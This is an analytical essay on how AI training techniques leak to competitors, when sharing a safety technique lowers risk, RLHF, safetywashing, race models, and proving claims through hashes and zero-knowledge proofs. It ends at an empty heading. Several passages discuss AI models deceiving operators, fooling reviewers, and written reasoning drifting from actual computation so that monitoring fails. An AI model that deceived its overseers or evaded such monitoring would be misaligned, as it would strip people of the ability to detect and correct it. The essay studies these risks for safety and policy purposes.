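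Knowledge that nobody tries to hide also spreads unevenly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace ideas through the US economy and measures the most common delay before a citation. That delay was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These figures are a poor guide to lead time because a determined competitor can act on a paper in its first week, years before citations to it peak.

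Two surveys asked managers how their firms protected inventions. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated being first as more effective than patents, and for manufacturing processes they also rated secrecy above patents. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reported on a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories. By then, secrecy and being first ranked at the top for products as well, and patents ranked near the bottom.

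A training method resembles a manufacturing process, since buyers see the finished model and not how the lab made it. The surveys suggest that secrecy suits such a method better than a patent, which would also require the lab to publish enough detail for others to reproduce it. But the ratings are the opinions of managers at manufacturers, such as chemical and machinery firms, whose competitors had to build plants before they could copy anything. Copying a training method mostly involves writing software, so Mansfield's year is probably too long an estimate for an AI lab.

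### Why the gap between models is a different measure

A more recent and often quoted figure is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that put it at just over four months. The two organisations may have measured different things, so the figures do not show that the gap has grown.

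A gap of three or four months between closed and open models' scores does not show that any given technique stays exclusive for that long. A model's score depends on compute, data and many techniques together, as the MIT study of "secret sauce" found when it tried to separate them. An open developer can match a closed model's score by spending more on training, or by distilling the closed model, without learning how the original developer reached it. A competitor that caught up with the invented lab on general tests would not necessarily have faithful reasoning.

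The gap between releases can also understate the first lab's lead, which starts when the lab has a working technique. That may be many months before it releases anything. A company that used a technique privately for a year and lost exclusivity four months after release would have had a 16-month lead.

A technique can also appear publicly in an open model before a closed one. The machine learning writer Raschka points out that the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B ran its layers more than once, about two months before the press reported that OpenAI's Astra did the same. Open models in general were months behind closed ones at the time, although OpenAI may have been using the method internally for longer.

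### What the o1 announcement gave away

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It withheld the method and showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, disclosed that OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering by using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also showed that scores rose both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning.

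On the six-level scale, OpenAI's disclosures about o1 covered existence, results and a good part of the direction. A competitor could learn that long chains of reasoning were worth the compute they used, and that more compute would improve them further. It still did not know what OpenAI rewarded, how OpenAI kept the training stable, or whether o1 searched through many possible answers as it worked.

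The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the finished version of o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple approach. In its first experiment, DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and rewarded it mainly for final answers that a program could check, which raised its score on the same competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, but neither of these more elaborate methods succeeded. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its own method or ruled these out, so DeepSeek spent some effort testing them.

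Four months matches the model's expected lead for naming a direction, but one case cannot confirm a rate, and people remember this case because it was fast. In February 2024, seven months before the announcement, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, so it might have built something like R1 without o1, though perhaps later or with less money behind it. OpenAI's real lead was also longer than four months, because it had its technique working before it announced it.

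Distillation complicates the case. SiliconANGLE repeats the allegation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT data to train R1. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepts that the web pages used to train its underlying model contained text written by other AI systems. If the allegation is true, some of the copying happened through OpenAI's product. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from the service, and the announcement is still the more likely source of the general direction.

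### Recurrent depth and a direction in the press

In the case of recurrent depth, the press rather than the developer made the research direction public. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses this method, also called a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI had published no paper on it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the report. In Kahn's account, however, OpenAI's researchers came close to confirming the direction, because they objected mainly to the alarm the report caused and said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable.

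In *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, Maier (2026) traces the idea of running the same layers more than once to a 2018 design, the Universal Transformer. By 3 September, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) was directing Chinese readers to the research, including a 2025 Google paper. In that paper, a network of *k* layers run *L* times performed nearly as well on many reasoning tasks as an ordinary network with *k* × *L* layers. Nanbeige's developers had published more practical detail. Raschka reports that they ran a stack of 22 layers twice and found that further passes added little while making training much slower.

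The press coverage added that a leading developer had apparently judged the method good enough for its best model. Most of the published experiments used far smaller models, so a competitor could reasonably have doubted that looping was worth trying at full scale. Several of the safety researchers Kahn consulted feared that OpenAI's example would lead others to adopt looping and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Raschka thought the method was a minor adjustment that could not explain Astra's quality, so a competitor that read the report and credited looping with Astra's success may have been misled.

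Two other developers announced looped models within twelve weeks. On 20 November, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presented a small open-weight model that runs its middle layers three times for each token (a word or piece of a word). Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that, in outside tests, the model matched a conventional one that uses about five times as many parameters per token. Three days later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its first looped model according to Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026). Maier adds that it has 750 billion parameters and that Z.ai claimed it was comparable to models three or four times as large, but released no benchmark scores for it.

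These dates do not show that the report led to either model. Both companies could have started from the published papers long before September, and a model of GLM-5.4's size takes months to design and train. Former OpenAI employees founded Thinking Machines, so knowledge of the design could also have come through them, though there is no evidence that it did. Outsiders also cannot tell whether either design is equivalent to Astra's. The 80 days between the report and Inkling 2 Mini therefore do not measure lead time.

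Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes a failed attempt in October 2026 to use a shortcut from a research paper, in which a finished model runs some of its middle layers again without retraining. The paper had reported gains on the MMLU-Pro test of 2.6 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion. Digisensus tried 34 configurations on a model with 125 billion parameters and dozens on one with 27 billion, and none improved the score by more than chance would explain. Because the shortcut skips training, looping may still be useful to a company that can train a model from scratch. But the failure suggests that a rate of 1/4 for a named direction could be too high for a follower with few resources, even if it is about right for a rich one.

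OpenAI's reply to the report gave competitors a little more information. To calm fears about monitoring, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted the day after the report, used this figure to guess that Astra makes three or four passes through its looped layers. The guess may be wrong, but a competitor could use it to decide which designs to test first. An independent lab whose research direction leaks will face similar safety questions at a time it did not choose, so it should decide beforehand which numbers it is willing to disclose.

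## When a competitor's copy helps safety and when it harms

An independent lab usually sees a competitor's copy as a loss, because the copy ends its lead. But if the technique makes the competitor's systems safer, the copy also achieves some of what the lab's safety research was meant to achieve. In that case, a lab that cares more about safety than income might want to give the competitor complete instructions.

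### A condition for a helpful copy

Suppose a fast follower's next system might fail badly, for example by deceiving its operators and causing serious harm. Let *s* be how much the probability of such a failure falls if the follower uses the safety part of the technique, and let *q* be the chance that it does. Let *c* be how much the capability spillover raises the probability of failure, since cheaper training lets the follower build a stronger system sooner and leaves less time for testing.

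If the follower always takes the capability part, *c* applies in full, while *s* applies only with probability *q*:

expected change in the follower's failure probability = *c* − *qs*

The copy reduces risk only if this change is negative, which requires

*q* > *c*/*s*

If the safety part of a technique lowers the failure probability by 1 percentage point (*s*) and the spillover from copying raises it by 0.4 points (*c*), the copy helps only when the chance that the follower uses the safety part (*q*) exceeds 40%. At a *q* of 60%, the copy lowers the failure probability by 0.2 points, and at 20%, the copy raises it by the same amount. A technique with no spillover helps at any *q* above zero. If *c* is larger than *s*, the copy does harm even when the follower is certain to use the safety part.

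A lab would have to guess all three numbers, but it would not need to know how likely the follower was to fail in the first place. The condition resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of how much publication helps attackers and defenders, except that here the same company gets both the benefit and the risk.

The effect of independent rediscovery depends on what the follower would find. If it would find the whole technique a year later anyway, publication brings both the harm and the benefit forward by a year. Both effects are then smaller, but the threshold for *q* stays at *c*/*s*. If the follower would soon find the saving in compute but never look for the safety part, most of *c* will happen whatever the lab does. If three-quarters of it would, publication adds only 0.1 points of risk, and *q* needs to exceed 10%.

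Companies' incentives give some reason to expect that pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little incentive to invest in reducing them, and that firms which invest heavily in doing so may lose ground to faster ones. A company in that position will look for savings first, and the same incentives make it less likely to use the safety part of someone else's published technique.

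### Taking the saving without the safety

A competitor that copies the hypothetical lab's training step saves compute immediately. To get the safety benefit, it also has to monitor the model's written reasoning and act on what the monitors find. It could instead finish with another round of training that rewards only correct answers, after which the written reasoning might no longer match the model's computation.

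So *q* is the chance that the follower keeps the reasoning faithful until release, pays for monitoring and acts on the warnings. If each has an independent 80% chance, *q* is about 51%, above the 40% threshold. At 70% each, *q* is about 34% and the copy does net harm.

An incomplete recipe could be worse for safety than a complete one. A follower can tell that the technique uses less compute from how quickly its test scores rise, but to measure faithfulness it needs planted deceptions and reviewers to look for them. So if the lab lists the ingredients but leaves out the settings, the follower's engineers will probably search for the settings that use the least compute. The missing details would then hold back safety more than capability. A lab that has decided to disclose its ingredients could raise *q* by also publishing its deception test and monitoring tools.

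The spillover can also help the lab. A careless company has a reason to adopt a safety method if it saves compute and to skip it if it needs extra compute. If nobody could separate the safety benefit from the compute saving, *q* would be close to 100% and a copy would help whenever *s* exceeded *c*.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute about capability spillover concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the model for outputs this network scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula.

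Christiano later explained the safety motive in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible ways to align an AI system, or make it do what people intend, involved people judging its actions. Most machine learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 considered such judgments too expensive to train on. He wanted a basic working version of this approach so that researchers could learn where it failed and move on to harder methods.

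RLHF became commercially important. OpenAI used it to make its language models follow instructions and then to train ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models also used RLHF.

Christiano defended the decision to publish, arguing that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other researchers would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought that holding it back would create an overhang, where people underestimate what AI systems can do and progress is more abrupt later. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days earlier.

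A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a convenient conversational assistant and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Their estimates moved closer as they compared assumptions. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both guesses covered the whole product, including its interface and the underlying model, so neither is an estimate of *c* for RLHF.

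The evidence was inconclusive about how much RLHF itself contributed. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated examples and a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only modest differences. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. Another commenter guessed that it had not been trained with RLHF. A third thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as it did.

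Another objection was that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. He replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the work harmful overall. The second reply is sound, and is the reason for comparing *qs* with *c*. The first helps his case only if the extra time was useful. Christiano conceded that the more advanced oversight methods he had hoped to study next needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so starting early helped less than he had planned.

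For RLHF, *q* was close to 100%, because customers want a model that follows instructions. The argument was about the sizes of *c* and *s*. RLHF made many ordinary failures rarer, but people can still get around the safeguards it trains, and a model may learn to produce bad answers that look good to reviewers. An independent lab whose technique customers would notice and pay for can expect the same argument about its work.

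### Safety scores that track general ability

A lab that wants to estimate *s* will probably start with safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or fairness. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how far these benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score, using the statistical component that explained the most variation between models (about 71% among the 26 chat models). They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on that score. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable model always ranked as safer. They treated anything below 40% as low.

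| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the conversational answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
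| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with general ability. A developer could therefore raise its score on one of these tests by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. MT-Bench measures roughly what RLHF trains for, so its high correlation with general ability supports the critics' view that this kind of alignment is hard to separate from usefulness.

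The study compares models, so it does not measure the spillover from any one technique. It suggests, though, that *s* may shrink over time. If the next generation of models will gain a safety property just by being more capable, the technique that supplies it today helps only temporarily. The negative correlations suggest that some risks grow with capability. More capable models knew more about biological weapons and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a technique that only made models more capable would probably worsen both.

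The study used models from 2024 or earlier and did not cover tests of transparency, the category closest to the invented step. The invented lab should still compare models with the same capability score to check whether its 94 caught deceptions reflect more than general capability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often dropped such controls in later work. They recommend choosing a test designed to separate safety from general capability, and reporting how strongly its results correlate with capability.

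### What rivals can share

Some kinds of safety research have little spillover to begin with. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of joint research between states such as the United States and China. Such research could advance the most capable AI systems worldwide, or help a rival catch up with the leader. It could expose sensitive information, such as details of a country's digital infrastructure. It could also let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor, a secret means of access, in shared software.

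Bucknall and colleagues judge verification mechanisms to be one of the two easier areas. These are technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much compute a training run used. Confirming a claim usually doesn't help anyone build a stronger model, and the parties can restrict the check to agreed facts. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Even so, inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner might build in a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Developing the mechanism in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make such a backdoor easier to discover.

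Shared protocols also tend to help safety when competitors adopt them. A protocol is a written, agreed procedure, such as how companies should report an accident involving AI. It mostly records what all the parties already know, so a rival gains little capability from helping to write it. The main problem is that states and companies try to shape standards to their own advantage.

Infrastructure and evaluations are harder cases. Software and computing clusters built for safety research can also serve capability research. Evaluations sometimes need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and these can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some reasoning models now receive that instruction by default. Anyone who wants to build a dangerous ability can also use a test for it as a target. Bucknall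 and colleagues conclude that rivals need to take more care when cooperating in these areas, not that they should avoid them.

Their ratings are expert judgments about states, and they deliberately compare the risks of cooperation without estimating its benefits. They are evidence about *c*, but not about *s* or *q*. The invented step is a training method with a large spillover, so it falls outside their safer areas. The lab could still share a protocol for monitoring written reasoning while keeping the step private. Sharing its deception test would be riskier, because followers could use the test to score their attempts to rebuild the step.

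Rivals shared a safety technique even during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries stood to gain from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. A lock does not make a bomb more destructive, so *c* was close to zero. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to stop officers from acting without orders, so *q* was high. For the invented step, *c* is not close to zero and *q* is only moderately high.

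Even a lock on weapons could increase the danger if it made leaders confident enough to give weapons to more units. AI safety techniques that solve only part of a problem raise a similar worry.

### Partial solutions mistaken for full ones

Some alignment researchers have argued that a lab may be right to hide a safety technique even if the technique has no capability spillover. If it solves a large part of the safety problem, well-funded companies might wrongly conclude that it solves all of it, and build dangerous systems before anyone solves the rest or persuades them that something is missing. An example is a method that trains an AI system on exactly the right goal but does nothing to stop the system from only pretending to pursue it.

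The condition can include this risk. Let *m* be the rise in failure probability when a follower that uses the safety part trusts it too much. Each follower that adopts the safety part then gains *s* − *m* instead of *s*, so the copy reduces risk only if

*q*(*s* − *m*) > *c*

With *s* at 1 point, *c* at 0.4 and *m* at 0.3, *q* must exceed 57% instead of 40%. Once *m* reaches 0.6, no value of *q* is high enough. Even if *c* is zero, the copy does harm whenever *m* is larger than *s*.

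The invented lab's figures show how overconfidence could cancel a real improvement. Reviewers missed 39 of 100 planted deceptions without the method and six with it. If the rate of attempted deception stayed the same, a follower that gave its model six and a half times as much work would miss as many deceptions as before. If it expanded the work tenfold because the model's reasoning now seemed trustworthy, it would miss more. Real deceptions might also be harder to spot than planted ones.

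Publishing the technique together with its flaws helps only if readers take those flaws seriously. A company that doubts AI systems will ever pretend to share its goals won't be deterred by a warning that the method fails to detect pretence. A stronger argument for publishing is that leading companies will build powerful systems whether or not they have a solution. If so, a partial solution does not cause them to go ahead, and *m* is small. A lab that kept the work secret would also lose outside criticism while trying to finish the whole solution alone, which a small team is unlikely to manage. Instead of publishing everything or staying silent, a lab could show the work to five or twenty people who understand its limits.

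The strength of the partial-solution argument depends on whether companies would otherwise wait. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to pause training and shelve a release over safety concerns suggest that developers sometimes do wait when safeguards are missing. A technique that seemed to supply those safeguards could end such a pause early, so *m* is probably above zero for at least some companies.

### What race models add

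Competition can also push a company to take less care, even when it understands the danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, assuming it will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A safe outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, while a disaster is worth nothing to anyone.

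Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d* in skill and chooses safety level *x*. To overtake it, the other team must choose a safety level just below *x* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *x*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind only if *x*(1 − *e*) is at least *x* − *d*, which simplifies to *x* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the other team a reason to overtake it.

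If the gap *d* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the trailing team then copies a technique that narrows the gap to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. A calculation about the trailing team alone would miss this effect. But if the leader copies the technique from a small lab, the gap widens and the model predicts more safety. A technique that helps both teams equally leaves the gap unchanged.

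In the full analysis, extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities also increases it. A lab that publishes how much compute it saved may therefore add to the pressure on its rivals, even if it withholds the method. In the model, however, safety always slows a team down. The invented step is different because a follower could use it to become both faster and safer, unless it discards the safety part.

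*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Robert Trager co-wrote, models developers that divide their effort between performance and safety. In the model, compute can become cheaper, much as it would for a company that copied the invented step. The effect depends on whether performance or safety improves faster with extra compute. If safety does, *c* could even be negative. Under many assumptions, it is also better to subsidise the developer that worries less about disaster, because the more cautious one will not give up as much safety to compete. This goes against the intuition that a lab should share only with careful rivals, but the result concerns subsidies, and the paper leaves open when developers should share insights that make them more productive.

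More recent models differ on whether information makes a race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low and do not race at all if it is high, but they find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. Openness about capabilities would help in that model but increases the danger in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. A lab cannot settle the question by picking the model that supports the decision it prefers.

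In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which offered a way to catch up. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A copied technique might therefore make a trailing company more careful by helping it catch up, and make any company that the trailing one overtakes less careful. Because the participants were playing a game, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real company.

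### What withholding leaves undone

If a lab withholds a safety technique, every other developer's systems stay less safe than they could be. A small lab serves few of the people AI systems could harm, so withholding the technique leaves most of them without its protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that competition distorts the incentives for responsible development, so models may advance faster than safeguards.

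To compare publication with secrecy, the lab has to add up the effects on all the developers that might copy the technique. Suppose there are ten, each with an *s* of 1 point and a *c* of 0.4 points. Eight are careful, with a *q* of 80%, and two are careless, with a *q* of 10%. If we ignore overconfidence and the effects of racing, each careful developer's failure probability falls by 0.4 points and each careless developer's rises by 0.3. The sum of the ten probabilities falls by 2.6 points, so publication helps overall.

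That conclusion depends on the careless companies being otherwise like the rest. If they would also use the saving most aggressively, with a *c* of 2 points each, their combined risk would rise by 3.8 points, more than the 3.2-point fall among the others. Sharing the technique with only the eight careful developers would keep that fall and avoid the rise as long as none of them leaked it, but the lab would need a way to tell which developers are careful.

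## Proving a claim without publishing the method

A lab that wants careful developers to adopt its technique has to give them evidence that the technique works. Without publishing the method, it can publish measurements, publish a short code that lets people check later whether a hidden document was changed, prove a mathematical statement about something secret, or let an outsider inspect the work in confidence.

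### Measurements without methods

In November 2026 OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, giving the *log-perplexity* of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. AI companies usually guard such measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the post to 22 November and notes that the test text came from OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

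Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower figure means better predictions. A model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 would score about 0.92. OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

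Pachocki published the figures because he wants developers to agree on limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, that none will cross until they can monitor AI systems better. Such an agreement needs a number that every developer can report. He conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

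Competitors could learn something useful from the post, although it left out the models' design, their training data and the methods that improved them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A competitor that had stopped expecting much from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would learn that OpenAI had found more to gain there. In a footnote, Pachocki also attributed most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

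Most of the objections concern comparison between companies. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and this changes the score. Suppose one model splits a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.8, while another splits it into 80 tokens and scores 1.0. Both totals are 80, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's recent model. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

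Microsoft avoided the problem when it followed OpenAI's example. As thezvi recounts, it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using the same tokenization as OpenAI and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. Microsoft described that access as a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider comparisons. Other developers would also need a shared test set, and a model trained on code like OpenAI's would have an advantage on OpenAI's test set.

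Even the trend within OpenAI's models is open to question. According to the newsletter, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its own tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Pachocki himself lists other limits. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without improving its score, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small gains near it could matter a lot.

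A more basic problem with the hypothetical lab's figure of 94 deceptions caught out of 100 is that the lab wrote the test, ran it and chose to report the result. The lab could let outsiders test the finished model with their own questions, which would show how the model behaves without revealing how it was trained. But competitors could use the answers to distill the model, and the outsiders would have no similar model trained without the step to compare it with.

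### Cryptographic commitments

A lab may also want to prove later that it had the technique first. One tool for this is a *cryptographic commitment*, a published code, usually a *hash*, that lets the author of a hidden document prove later what the document contained when the code was published. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

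To commit to its training step, the invented lab would write out the full procedure, add a long random number, and compute the hash of the whole file. It would then publish the hash somewhere with a date that other people trust, such as a newspaper or a public archive. If a competitor announced the same step a year later, the lab could release the file, and anyone could recompute the hash and check it against the published one.

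The random number prevents a competitor from guessing what is in the file. Suppose the lab had committed only to a short standard form listing its settings, and a competitor knew the form and had narrowed the settings to 2,000 combinations. The competitor could hash all 2,000 versions in under a second and see which one matched the lab's published hash. With a 256-bit random number in the file, the competitor would have to guess that number too, which is not feasible.

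A hash on its own reveals nothing useful about the method, but it proves only that a particular document existed by a particular date and has not changed since. The document could describe a technique that doesn't work, or one that the lab copied from somebody else. A dishonest lab could also publish hashes of ten contradictory descriptions and release only the description that turned out to be right. If the lab loses the file or changes a single character, it can no longer prove anything with the hash.

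A commitment, such as a published hash, is useful when the proof can wait. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software can publish a hash of their report, then release the report once the company has fixed the flaw. An independent lab can use a commitment to protect its claim to credit for a technique. The lab could also hash its results, ingredients and settings as separate files, so that it can later reveal one without revealing the others. But a commitment gives customers no reason to believe today that the technique makes models safer.

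### Google's secret quantum circuits

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2026 Google used one to announce a new result while keeping the method secret, and outsiders tested both the proof and the secrecy within weeks.

The result concerned elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much else. Each user has a private key and a matching public key, and an ordinary computer cannot work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do so by running Shor's algorithm, but no such machine exists yet. Researchers estimate what this would require by counting *logical qubits*, the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine how long it would run.

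On 31 March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for breaking the 256-bit keys that Bitcoin uses, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier design by gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run the new circuits and, with preparation in advance, find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

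The same Google team had published full details of its earlier attacks on another system, RSA. This time it withheld the circuits because it thought attackers might use detailed designs before the owners of vulnerable systems could replace their cryptography. It still wanted those owners to know how much computing power an attack would need, since anyone who overestimated this might put off the change for too long. Babbush and Neven (2026) add in a shorter account, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that Google had discussed the disclosure with the US government. They also warn that estimates without evidence could themselves damage a cryptocurrency, whose value depends on public confidence, so Google could not publish the estimates alone.

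### What Google proved

Google's proof covered only *point addition*, the step that accounts for most of the attack's computation. For the version that uses fewer qubits, Google proved that it had a circuit with at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates and 17 million total operations, and that this circuit gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs. For the version that uses fewer gates, the limits were 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

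Google wrote a checking program that did four things with the secret circuit:

1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash for publication, which committed Google to that one circuit.
2. It generated the 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own contents, so that Google could not choose easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and stopped if an answer was wrong.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked them against the limits.

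Google ran this program inside software that records every step of a computation and produces a short proof that the program finished. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰, of passing 9,024 independent tests. So many tests are needed because a cheat could keep making trivial changes to a bad circuit, getting a new set of tests each time, until one version passed. Occasional errors matter little here, since a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs makes Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

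Readers can calculate the gate and qubit counts for the full attack from those for one point addition. The attack uses 28 point additions, each with 3 × 2¹⁶ extra gates to look up values in a table. It also needs 16 extra qubits in total. For the low-qubit version, this gives 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the announced 90 million. The qubit count is 1,175 + 16, or 1,191, which is within the announced 1,200.

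The announcement did reveal that the circuit used ordinary reversible arithmetic, combined many additions into one by means of tables, and cleared its temporary memory by measuring it. Babbush and colleagues considered these techniques safe to reveal because recent work in the field already used them. Commitments are also sensitive to exactly what is hashed. The published hashes changed between two versions of the paper, although the circuits did not, because Google had switched to hashing the circuit files directly.

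### The forged proof

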